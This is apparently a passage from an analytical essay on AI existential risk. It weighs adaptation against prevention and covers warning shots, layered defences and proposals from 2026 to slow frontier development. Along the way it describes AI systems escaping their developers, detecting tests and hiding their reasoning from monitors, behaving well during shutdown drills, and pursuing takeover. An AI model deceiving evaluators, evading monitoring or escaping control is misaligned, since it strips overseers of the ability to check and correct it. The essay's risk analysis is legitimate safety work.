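Competition discourages voluntary incident reporting, because a company that looks hard for its own failures and publishes them appears more dangerous than one that does neither. Honest companies are at less of a disadvantage if the law requires every company to report and outsiders check the records. But gradual disempowerment produces few incidents to report, because the owners see nothing wrong. Governments would have to track slower changes, such as the share of national income that goes to wages, the share of official decisions that no person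 has examined, and the number of organisations that could still work for a week without AI.

The hardest task is to keep people economically and politically necessary. Taxing AI companies and sharing the money would prevent poverty, and Kulveit and his co-authors include redistribution among their possible responses. But redistribution would not restore people's bargaining power, because a government that pays everyone an income can also threaten to stop paying it. Giving every citizen shares in AI companies is somewhat better, as long as courts prevent the government from taking the shares back.

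A country could also reserve some work for people, including jobs that give them power over the state, such as those of judges, police officers and soldiers. Such a rule would bind all domestic companies equally, but the country might fall behind others. If the rule lowered growth by one percentage point a year, a rival that started equally rich would be about 22 per cent richer after 20 years, which a rich country could probably tolerate. At five points a year, the rival would be more than two and a half times as rich, and could spend the difference on its army. The reserved jobs might then last only if rivals agreed to reserve them too, and such an agreement, like a halt, would be hard to verify.

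Limits on reliance would also make a sudden escape easier to deal with. A society that still has people who can run its hospitals, courts and power stations can get by with its AI switched off. As it loses those skills, a shutdown becomes more harmful, and an official who has to order one on uncertain evidence is more likely to wait.

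## Whether society can adapt to a catastrophe that allows no second attempt

Societies usually get better at handling a danger after it has hurt them. Vaccine developers set themselves a faster target after Covid-19, and Irish hospitals learned from a cyberattack how well they could run on paper. The main argument against relying on adaptation to AI is that an existential catastrophe would not allow this kind of learning. It has four premises:

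1. Adaptation works by learning from failure.
2. An existential catastrophe leaves nobody able to use what it teaches.
3. Smaller failures don't teach enough to prevent the final one.
4. The time between a clear warning and the catastrophe may be too short.

Anyone who accepts all four has to rely on prevention for dangers that might be existential, however well society recovers from everything else.

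The core of the argument appears in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which separates dangers that humanity could endure from those it could not. Even a world war is endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. People learned to manage car crashes, epidemics and industrial accidents by trial and error, since these happened many times and left survivors. An existential catastrophe can happen only once, so Bostrom calls it "unworkable" to wait for the damage, limit it and learn from it.

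David Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, applied the point to AI when an Elon University study asked him and more than 200 others how people could become resilient to it. He answered that all other efforts at resilience are "meaningless if humanity goes extinct", and called for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. "Meaningless" goes too far, because someone who puts extinction at 60 per cent should still want hospitals to have backups for the 40 per cent chance that humanity survives. Krueger's more careful claim, that measures short of a ban may reduce the risk but not to an acceptable level, is harder to answer.

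Almost by definition, an existential catastrophe leaves nobody able to use its lessons. People living under AI systems that had taken power might understand exactly what had gone wrong, but they could do nothing about it. An essay on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, disputes that such catastrophes are possible, arguing that people are not powerful enough to build a weapon that kills everyone but are capable enough to recover from their technological mistakes. Humanity has recovered from all its mistakes so far, but the danger could still be real and people could have been lucky. A hostile AI system might also seek out survivors, which weapons and design errors don't do.

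### Wildavsky on trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people become safer by taking risks and learning from what goes wrong. In *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter to *American Scientist* after the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, he wrote that "without error there is no learning". The first models of a machine are unreliable, and later ones improve because people have found the faults. He thought the steam engine could never have met a requirement to show in advance that nothing could go wrong.

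Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) develops this into a contrast between anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, and resilience, which means recovering from them in better shape. He thinks resilience is usually better because dangers are hard to predict and the same technology often brings both harm and safety, so a ban may also stop something that would have saved lives. According to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of the book, Wildavsky prefers anticipation only when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it.

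By that rule, society should rely on resilience to deal with the risk of AI takeover, because nobody can predict a takeover well, and nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. However, the rule applies less well to halting AI development than to most precautions. A government can stop a system's development without knowing how the system might fail, which an engineer would need to know to make it safe.

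Wildavsky's own reasoning also shows where resilience stops working. Under his "rule of sacrifice", a whole system stays stable because its parts take risks and some of them fail. When a company goes bankrupt, its competitors learn from its mistakes and the economy carries on. This works only if the parts fail separately. Short notes Wildavsky's caveat that backups help as long as they don't fail together with whatever they back up. A hundred hospitals that run the same AI model might all fail on the same day, and in an extinction no part survives to learn anything. In his letter Wildavsky mocks cautious people by comparing them to a film gangster who warns Louie that his first mistake will be his last, but that warning is correct for an existential catastrophe.

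Despite his slogans, Wildavsky wanted a balance between prevention and adaptation, in which society would guard in advance against only the most likely or most dangerous evils. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, accept that where the slightest error could spread through a system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. But they worry that people can imagine endless disasters, and that a society could use up its resources preparing for ones that never come.

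Wildavsky's argument is a good reply to someone who demands precautions against a danger she thinks barely possible. But someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15 per cent can't use it consistently unless she lowers her estimate, because that estimate places AI among the likeliest and most dangerous evils.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan can argue for adaptation more easily than someone who estimates a high risk, because they decline to give an estimate. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that resilience should be the overarching approach to catastrophic risks, and that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse. But they describe what they consider the median outcome, and a person can agree with them about that while fearing the worst 15 per cent of outcomes.

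### Accidents that people survive

Even if nobody can learn from the final catastrophe, people might learn enough from smaller ones. Jackson expects many of these, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and with little slack between them. Nobody can foresee every combination of failures, and one failure sets off the next before anyone understands what is happening. Companies are now adding fast, unpredictable AI agents to systems that already had these properties.

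Jackson describes four possible futures by comparing AI accidents to fires. In the mildest, small fires break out occasionally and the benefits of AI easily outweigh the damage. In the next, fires are larger or more frequent, but AI is still worth having. In the third, wildfires cause slightly more harm than AI does good. The worst is a firestorm, in which destructive incidents are frequent, spread across borders and cause harm that far outweighs AI's benefits.

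He argues that resilience would give countries and companies an advantage in all four, and a larger one in the worse ones. In his illustration, a country that adopts advanced AI late but suffers 5 per cent less damage from accidents eventually overtakes the country that adopted it first. If he is right, governments have a selfish reason to pay for resilience, which partly answers the complaint that its benefits are spread too widely for anyone to fund it.

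This reply is limited because Jackson assumes that none of his futures, even the firestorm, ends in extinction. He chose them because other writers concentrate on the extremes, and his case for resilience is persuasive within that range. But Perrow's theory also applies outside it. If accidents in complex systems are inevitable whatever precautions people take, and one possible accident is existential, the theory becomes a reason not to build the system.

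People also can't learn much about a large accident from small ones unless the small ones resemble it. Bostrom notes that impacts from small meteors help scientists estimate the risk from a large one, but that most serious existential risks have no such precedent. Many of Jackson's examples are ordinary blunders, such as agents deleting a company's code or leaking sensitive information. A company that suffers one will probably improve its backups and permissions, but it won't learn much about a system that deliberately deceives its overseers, because such a system would avoid the mistakes that expose a careless one.

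Accidents also don't make a country safer unless it uses them to strengthen its defences. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a procedure for this, modelled on those in other security-critical industries. AI companies would decide before a release what counts as an incident, and would report incidents promptly to a government agency. The agency would have access to the system, contain the problem and then strengthen defences against future incidents.

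### What a warning shot would show

A warning shot is supposed to reveal the larger danger directly, which ordinary accidents can't do. How much it reveals depends on whether dangerous systems would show signs of being dangerous before they could cause a catastrophe.

Suppose someone puts the chance that AI is heading for a takeover at 15 per cent. If it isn't, she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that carelessness will cause an incident that looks like a warning shot. The table shows what her estimate of the takeover risk should be afterwards, depending on how likely a system heading for a takeover would be to cause a visible incident first.

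| Chance of a visible incident before a takeover | Her estimate after an incident | Her estimate if there is no incident |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35% | 8% |
| 20% | 15% | 15% |
| 10% | 8% | 17% |

In the first row, a single incident more than doubles her estimate, which should turn her against building if her break-even risk is 25 per cent. In the second, dangerous and harmless systems cause visible incidents equally often, so she learns nothing from whether one occurs. In the last row, the dangerous systems mostly hide, so a long quiet period slightly raises her estimate.

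People who agree about the facts of an incident can therefore disagree about what it means. Someone who expects AI systems to try and fail before they succeed should have become more worried after July's attack on Hugging Face. Someone who thinks a badly contained test would produce such an attack anyway should have changed her mind much less. A year without incidents also shouldn't reassure her unless she trusts developers to notice any that occur.

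Waiting for a real warning shot means accepting real harm, and the first one might come from a system that is already too capable to stop. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks how researchers could instead set up controlled scenarios convincing enough to serve as warning shots. These would be much safer, though the more carefully researchers control a demonstration, the easier it is for sceptics to call it contrived. The paper also asks how a warning shot leads to useful change, and suggests studying how people reacted to similar events in the past.

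*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to build AGI and reaches a pessimistic conclusion about whether society can adapt to such a catastrophe. Each developer in the model chooses between going first and letting a rival go first. A disaster would hurt the developer equally in either case, so the expected harm doesn't affect its choice. A warning shot that makes everybody more afraid of a disaster therefore doesn't change the race.

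A warning shot can even speed up the race if each developer thinks its own system is the safer one. For the careful developer in the earlier example, with a 50 per cent risk against its rival's 75, going first lowers the expected loss by a quarter of the damage a disaster would do. The worse it believes a disaster would be, the more reason it has to hurry. The paper concludes that a warning shot works only if it changes what developers stand to gain or lose, for instance by leading governments to make them liable for harm.

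The cancellation applies only to the choice between going first and going second. A developer that becomes more afraid of disaster has more reason to prefer a halt that binds its rivals, because a halt lowers the risk from everyone's systems. So a warning shot could still matter a great deal if it frightened governments into offering such a halt. The incidents of 2026 had not done so by December, but they also did far less harm than the warning shots people usually imagine.

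### If AI progress speeds up

A convincing warning is of little use if the catastrophe follows within weeks. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, explain how that could happen. They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and years of progress take months or less.

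Whether AI progress accelerates depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. Better AI systems act like a larger research workforce, but improvements also get harder to find. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, because the workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the added difficulty, and slows down if *r* is below 1. Estimates from historical data put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation.

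Adaptation would be much harder at ten times the speed, because the six months of warning in the worked example on the adaptation buffer would shrink to about 18 days. AI might also shorten the 24 months that the defence takes. Chan and colleagues expect that threats and defences could keep pace in cybersecurity, but not in biology, where people still have to make and distribute vaccines.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is uncertain. The limited data suggest that software alone will not drive an intelligence explosion if experiments need more and more computing power as models grow, but nobody knows whether they do. AI systems might also become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before they do so generally, which would leave more time.

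The acceleration would take many months to reach full speed, which would provide a warning, but at first only the companies would see it. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to collect standard measurements of how much AI research the companies have automated. They also conclude that normal policymaking would be too slow once an explosion had started, and that governments should therefore prepare policies beforehand and activate them as the evidence comes in. For example, a legislature could now pass a law that takes effect when automation reaches a stated level.

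### Preparing before anything has failed

This suggests a better reply to the whole argument, which is that adaptation doesn't have to wait for a failure. A government can buy respirators before a pandemic and test a shutdown order for a data centre before any AI system escapes. Short makes a similar point against Wildavsky, observing that scientists discover many hazards through research and careful monitoring. Microsoft's tests, rather than an attack, led to the repair of DNA-screening software.

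Bostrom's argument allows for adaptation prepared in advance. He asks for foresight about new threats and a willingness to act early and pay for it, and a stockpile satisfies this as well as a treaty does. His argument counts against waiting and reacting, which is only one kind of adaptation. A government can also do this if it regulates AI only after each accident.

Adaptation in advance also has weaknesses. An untried defence may fail, as America's did against Covid-19 despite its top score for preparedness. Drills help, and Wildavsky would presumably have approved of them. A hospital that practises a week without computers makes its mistakes when they do little harm. But people can only rehearse a danger that somebody has thought of, and nobody can stage a realistic takeover by a system cleverer than the people running the exercise.

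Adapting is even harder when the danger is an intelligent opponent. An AI system might well read the plan for shutting it down, recognise a drill and behave well until it was over. The case for preparation is therefore strongest for dangers that don't respond to it, such as a flood or a virus after its release, and weakest for an AI takeover.

### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, offer a way to work out how much each kind of effort is worth. They describe three layers of defence, all of which a danger has to get through before it kills everyone:

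- Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting.
- Response stops it from becoming a global one.
- Resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everybody or making long-term recovery impossible.

"Resilience" has a much narrower meaning here than elsewhere in this debate, and "prevention" a broader one. A company's refusal to fill a terrorist's order for DNA belongs to the prevention layer here, but elsewhere it counts as adaptation because it does not change or restrict AI.

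Let *c* be the probability that the danger gets past prevention, *g* the probability that it then gets past response, and *e* the probability that it then gets past resilience. The probability of extinction is

p = c × g × e

If *c* is 50 per cent, *g* is 40 per cent and *e* is 10 per cent, the risk is 2 per cent. Halving any one of them halves the risk, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend asking which is easiest to halve. Cutting *e* from 10 to 5 per cent lowers the risk by 1 percentage point, while cutting *c* from 50 to 40 per cent lowers it by only 0.4 points, even though the cut to *c* is twice as large in percentage points.

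The formula requires conditional probabilities, and it is easy to understate the risk by using general ones. Suppose each of the three layers stops 70 per cent of dangers in general. Multiplying the three 30 per cent failure rates gives a risk of 2.7 per cent. But an AI system that has deceived its developer is probably good at deceiving other people too. If it has a 30 per cent chance of getting past the first layer, then an 80 per cent chance of getting past response and a 90 per cent chance of getting past resilience, the risk is 21.6 per cent, eight times as high.

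Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify an engineered pandemic as a "cascading" risk, which grows in many steps and so gives people many chances to intervene. It spreads from person to person, so it may miss isolated communities. Their AI example is an agent that kills humans to stop them from interfering with its goals. This risk probably grows through "leverage", in a few large steps with few chances to respond. In its last phase it is an "agency" risk, because the agent is deliberately trying to reach everyone and can anticipate the survivors' plans. A remote shelter offers good protection from a virus but much less from an agent that knows where the shelter is.

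When a catastrophe is almost certain to get past one layer of defence, halving that probability is usually very hard, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise working on the other layers. For example, people might deflect a large asteroid or survive its impact on stored food, but they could hardly stop the impact from becoming a global disaster. If an AI takeover would almost certainly get past both response and resilience, most of the effort should go into prevention. In 2020 Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classed the AI agent as an "unseen" risk, one whose creators are unaware of the possible harm. Many developers now say openly that such harm might happen, which would make it an "accident" risk. For some accident risks, the team suggests giving up the technology in favour of something safer.

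For most other dangers they recommend spending on all three layers, since each becomes harder to improve after the easy measures are in place. They admit that their analysis leaves out how the layers affect one another. Wildavsky and Nichols, in *Nuclear Power Regulation*, warn that reactor safety systems can interfere with each other, so adding more often fails to make a plant safer. AI could cause a similar problem if a company used one model both to run its network and to watch for intruders.

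Survivable disasters can also weaken the layers. The deadliest accident in aviation history, a runway collision between two planes, happened after a terrorist attack closed another airport and the diverted traffic blocked the usual taxiing route. People living with constant AI accidents might learn from them, as Jackson hopes, but they might also be too exhausted and divided to deal with the next one.

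### What a 20 per cent risk consists of

Suppose someone puts the total risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 20 per cent, with 5 points from misuse and 15 from takeover. The three layers might look like this, with invented figures:

| | Misuse | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Gets past prevention | 50% | 25% |
| Then gets past response | 40% | 75% |
| Then gets past resilience | 25% | 80% |
| Existential catastrophe | 5% | 15% |

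Now suppose that a large programme of adaptation strengthens the response layer. Early detection, masks and clean air halve the chance that a misuse attack becomes a global catastrophe, from 40 to 20 per cent, which leaves 2.5 points of risk. Shutdown drills and manual controls do less against a takeover, and reduce the figure from 75 to 67.5 per cent. That leaves 13.5 points, for a total of 16. (The true total would be slightly higher, because some of the people saved from a plague might still face a takeover later.)

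The programme greatly reduces the risk from misuse but removes only a fifth of the total risk. A preventive measure that halved the takeover risk and did nothing about misuse would leave a total risk of 12.5 per cent.

The same programme reduces the total risk much more for someone whose 20 per cent consists mainly of misuse. The next table shows the total risk that remains for different mixtures of misuse and takeover risk, and for different effects of adaptation on takeover, assuming that adaptation always halves the misuse risk.

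| Misuse and takeover, in points | No effect on takeover | Takeover cut by a tenth | Takeover cut by three-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 5 | 12.5% | 12% | 11% |
| 10 and 10 | 15% | 14% | 12% |
| 5 and 15 | 17.5% | 16% | 13% |
| 0 and 20 | 20% | 18% | 14% |

If her break-even risk is 15 per cent, then in every column of the first row adaptation is enough to justify building. In the third row it is enough only if it removes three-tenths of the takeover risk. Two people who both put the risk at 20 per cent and agree about what adaptation can do may therefore reach opposite conclusions about a halt. She must also check that her 20 per cent doesn't already allow for the adaptation she expects, or she will count that adaptation twice.

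Few people publish their estimates in enough detail for this calculation. Will MacAskill does, giving 2.6 per cent for misaligned AI and perhaps 8 per cent for other uses of AI. Halving the 8 per cent and cutting the 2.6 per cent by a tenth, as before, lowers his total from 10.6 to about 6.3 per cent, a reduction of two-fifths. But the 8 per cent may include dangers such as a permanent dictatorship, against which a stockpile of respirators is no help. Paul Christiano's 2023 estimate of 22 per cent covers only AI takeover, so the cut of a tenth applies to all of it and lowers it to about 20 per cent.

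The reduction in takeover risk is the hardest of these figures to defend because it depends on how a takeover would happen. If AI systems can gain power only after armies and ministries depend on them, as in Ajeya Cotra's scenario, limiting that dependence might remove far more than a tenth of the risk. But if a system could escape its developer and become unstoppable within 18 days, even a one-tenth reduction seems optimistic.

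## Slowing development to gain time for adaptation

The more adaptation people finish before dangerous systems arrive, the more it can reduce the risk, so many people who reject a halt want to slow development. According to AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, even people who feared extinction used to mostly dismiss or ignore this idea, and tried to work out how to build a safe superintelligence instead. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies endorsed slowing down.

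### What the three proposals ask for

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then improve faster than people can understand or control them. It asks only that the American government support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

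The signatories disagree about how much slowing they want. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world has to coordinate to slow a "deadly race". In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, a policy writer who also signed, as saying that most signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. If AI research would otherwise speed up tenfold, and a slowdown held it to three times the present rate, six months of warning would still shrink to two, leaving defenders less time than they have now.

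Amodei went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Companies would go on training models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. They check whether it follows the safety practices it claims to follow, including during training, and they report incidents.
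2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says that some of this is legally difficult and will need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

He believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent it on alignment, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Elon Musk endorsed the call but seems to have had a different kind of slowdown in mind. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would delay misuse but would not prevent a system from escaping before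 its release, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

Paul Christiano makes a more specific proposal in the Patel interview from November. He argues that companies should pause algorithmic progress, meaning the search for better ways to train models, until they can protect their model weights and research secrets. He wants this slowdown so that companies can still stop later. If a company held back a dangerous system and someone stole it, the company would be racing against the thief and could not stop without letting the thief get ahead.

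His view had become more urgent within weeks. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. By November he put the risk of a takeover in the next year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. His probability that AI research will keep accelerating had also risen from a half to about two thirds, though he said he had low confidence in the data.

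| | *Pacing the Frontier* | Amodei | Christiano |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would slow | Automated AI development, if governments later decide to slow it | Improvement in the capabilities of frontier models | The search for better training methods |
| Who would verify it | Left open; the tools don't exist yet | Evaluators inside each company, and governments later | Not settled; he calls for transparency and shared safety standards |
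| How long | Not stated | "An extra year or two" | Until companies can secure weights and secrets |
| What the time is for | Security measures, oversight and emerging risks | Alignment, interpretability and testing | Security, governance and risk management |

Almost everything in the last row is prevention. The letter mentions that society may need time, but none of the three proposals includes a plan for hospitals, power grids or respirators. Anyone who wants a slowdown so that society can adapt will have to supply an adaptation plan.

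### What had happened by December 2026

Companies had carried out part of Amodei's first step. Three METR researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic reviewing its private data. They published an assessment on 5 November (listed among the references in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*), but Christiano complained, according to Infobae, that the researchers could not publish what they had seen. OpenAI had promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and it brought in what Mowshowitz calls "somewhat embedded evaluators" in *AI #195*.

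Ordinary tests are unreliable when a model knows it is being watched. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Evaluators who can see the training process can partly get round this problem because they learn more than those who see only a model's behaviour in a test, but they can't stop a release unless the company or the law gives them that power.

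The second step had produced no joint limit on progress. The closest thing to one was a proposed measure. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI proposed perplexity as a measure for pacing and published figures on how the perplexity of its models after pretraining had improved over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. A limit on perplexity would cover improvements from both extra chips and better algorithms. But it would not cover what a model gains from later training, which provides much of its skill at long tasks such as hacking, and companies would all have to measure perplexity on the same text.

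Governments had mostly rejected the third step. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, writes that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", while President Xi called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". The essay gave Xi some reason to think so, because it calls for both global coordination and tighter restrictions on selling chips to China, and argues that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, two researchers who disagree about how soon superintelligence will come, agreed in a debate hosted by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that America should stop antagonising China if it may one day need a treaty. Trump and Xi later agreed to talk about AI safety but did not agree to any limits.

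Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar put forward a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress on 23 September. Its title suggests that it is closer to a halt than a slowdown.

Meanwhile the companies kept releasing models. In mid-November Mowshowitz listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2, and Google's Hydrogen and Neon. Anthropic's delay, announced at the end of the month, postpones training its next model but doesn't stop its researchers from looking for better algorithms, so it isn't the pause Christiano asked for.

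### When a slowdown helps

The worked example from the adaptation buffer shows how a slowdown can add time. In it, a dangerous capability becomes widely available after 10 months and the defence against it takes 24 months, so society is exposed for 14 months. Suppose developers work at half speed for the first year.

| Scenario | Widely available after | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 10 months | 14 months |
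| Everyone works at half speed for a year | 16 months | 8 months |
| The same, then double speed until they have caught up | 14 months | 10 months |
| Everyone works at half speed for a year, but defenders start six months late | 16 months | 14 months |
| Only the closed companies slow down | 10 months | 14 months |

Slowing development to half speed for a year gains six months for adaptation, which is useful but leaves society exposed for another eight months. The other rows of the table show how easily society could lose that gain.

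The last row matters most for misuse. If developers of open-weight models keep working at full speed, terrorists get the capability as soon as they would have without a slowdown. After eight months, the closed companies would have given up their four-month lead without protecting anyone. This conclusion is too pessimistic if open-weight developers depend on the leaders, for instance by training on the outputs of closed models (distillation, which Amodei wants to restrict). A slowdown by the closed companies does more to prevent loss of control, at least while only they could build a system that might cause it.

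Defences also have to improve faster than attackers do. Slowing frontier development doesn't stop existing capabilities from spreading, and the best open-weight model is only six or seven months behind the frontier in hacking. After a year-long pause at the frontier, anyone could probably download a model about as good at hacking as today's best. The year would be worth having only if defenders had improved by more than attackers had gained.

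A one-year slowdown might not give maintainers of open-source software enough time to catch up. At their recent pace, they would need more than three years to work through the reports already on Anthropic's dashboard. A slowdown would not give them extra money or staff, and attackers would have the same year to find the remaining flaws. felipecalerof's blog post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that time spent close to a dangerous capability is especially valuable for preparation, but also gives thieves longer to steal the model's weights. Staying there without doing useful work could therefore leave everyone worse off.

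Finally, development must not rebound after the slowdown. A contributor to the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire* suggests that progress may partly catch up with its old trend once a pause ends, so that powerful AI comes later but the final dangerous period is shorter. This is likely if a slowdown restrains only one input to progress. Companies that stopped improving their algorithms but kept buying chips would have far more computing power when they started again, and if they stopped buying chips instead, researchers would have a backlog of untested ideas. A rebound does the most harm to defences that can begin only once people see what the new models can do, because the slowdown comes too early to help with them. A gradual return to full speed would reduce the problem, though every company would then want to be the first to accelerate.

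### Too much delay, or too little

The best-known objection to slowing down is that rivals would catch up. The last row of the table supports this objection to a slowdown by a few companies, but not to one that everybody joins. Mowshowitz thinks people worry far too much about rivals simply overtaking the leading American companies during a pause, and that theft of the model weights could be a much bigger problem.

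If so, the timing of the pause matters a great deal. Nick Bostrom would have companies build AGI quickly and pause afterwards, because research on the real system teaches more. But the system is also most worth stealing at that point. Christiano's plan deals with this by putting security first. Companies could still pause again later, as Bostrom wants, with less fear of theft.

The plan's condition for ending the pause may be impossible to meet. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors consider it implausible that a company could protect model weights against a superpower. If they are right and Christiano's standard is security against China, his temporary pause becomes indefinite. A less demanding standard might work. A company has some chance of guarding a model kept on its own premises, but almost none of guarding one that runs in data centres all over the world.

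A slowdown with a fixed end date may end before the work is done, while one that lasts until a condition is met may never end. A law could make a slowdown expire after a fixed term unless legislators vote to renew it. But legislators are slow. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a full day to say hello. A slow legislature might fail to lift a slowdown that is no longer needed, but it might just as easily fail to renew one that still is.

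Delaying AI's benefits is a weaker objection to a slowdown than it sounds. Rodriguez points out that if companies stopped building stronger models tomorrow, everyone could keep using the present ones, which she thinks could still transform science and medicine. For someone who shares Amodei's 25 per cent estimate and counts only the people who would die while waiting, the delay formula justifies a one-year slowdown if it lowers the risk by about 0.6 percentage points. That person could doubt that a year would achieve even this much, but would then have to be very pessimistic about safety research, which is an odd reason to go faster.

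Others object that a year or two is too little. Amodei's claim that it would "greatly reduce" the risk depends on how quickly research makes AI safer. If research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, two years would lower a 25 per cent risk to about 20 per cent. If it removes half each year, the risk would fall to about 6 per cent. Only the second looks like a great reduction, and no one has measured the rate. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will find a solution while improving themselves, which would leave people depending on those systems before anyone has a reliable way to control them.

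Amodei (2026) is more confident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says that the risk from AI depends on how developers build it, and rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. This is surely right as far as it goes, and it is a good reason not to treat anyone's P(doom) as a constant. But he also says that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that careful operation and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence.

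People who want to gain more than a year or two also disagree about when to start. One objection in the debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil was that if companies pause now, people still won't understand what is at stake. A pause might therefore use up political support before it matters most. *We're not ready* takes the opposite view, that a ban on going beyond the current state of the art would probably be welcome, even with weak enforcement at home and no progress abroad, because it would show the world how serious the danger is. Anthropic's delay is a small test of whether slowing down sends such a signal. OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails and carried on, which suggests that a weak signal has a weak effect, but a government ban would be a much stronger signal.

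Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but doesn't want the AI industry to regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning that race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. A limit on the rate of progress can help the leading company by keeping its competitors behind. That is a reason for governments to set the limit, but not an argument for or against having one.

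### Whether preparing for harm weakens the will to prevent it

Adaptation and a slowdown can help each other. A slowdown gives hospitals time to practise working without computers, and a country whose hospitals can do that is better able to switch off a data centre. But the two also compete for money and attention.

Moral hazard is the economists' term for people taking less care to avoid a loss because they are protected against it, as when a driver with full insurance parks on an unsafe street. The worry about AI is that a visible resilience programme would reassure voters, give companies a reason to release models sooner, and offer politicians an easier alternative to regulation. Technology companies have already invoked resilience to argue against regulation.

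Some reduction in prevention would be rational, just as a country with good flood defences can sensibly build closer to the river. The reduction becomes a problem when it is larger than the added protection justifies. In the earlier example, a large programme of adaptation lowered the total risk from 20 per cent to 16 per cent. If people then let dangers get past prevention a quarter more often, the total would return to 20 per cent, cancelling the programme's benefit.

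Some environmentalists feared that talk of adaptation or geoengineering would weaken support for cutting emissions, so climate researchers have tested this for years. Nobody seems to have tested for a similar effect with AI.

In *Knowledge About Aerosol Injection Does Not Reduce Individual Mitigation Efforts*, Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) gave more than 650 people the chance to pay for real cuts in emissions, after telling some of them that spraying particles into the upper atmosphere might partly cool the planet. The people who were told this paid for more cuts than the others, apparently because the idea frightened them. Carrico and colleagues (2015) studied adaptation itself and found little sign that reading about it reduced support for cutting emissions.

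Two other studies did find moral hazard. Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) had 984 American adults read about ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air. Some descriptions indirectly lowered support for policies to cut emissions by making climate change seem less threatening. The effect was stronger among conservatives.

The clearest effect comes from *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019), which reports six experiments. Participants decided whether to introduce a carbon tax, and some could also choose a painless measure, enrolling households in green electricity by default. In the first experiment, offering this measure reduced support for the tax from about 70 to 55 per cent. The drop disappeared when researchers told participants how little the measure would achieve.

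People seem to worry less when they think an easy measure has dealt with the problem, but not when the measure is alarming or they know its limits. If the same holds for AI, a government could buy respirators without weakening support for regulation, provided it said plainly that respirators would not help against an AI takeover. OpenAI's billion-dollar programme for water companies looks more like an easy measure, because it requires nothing of voters and does not slow development.

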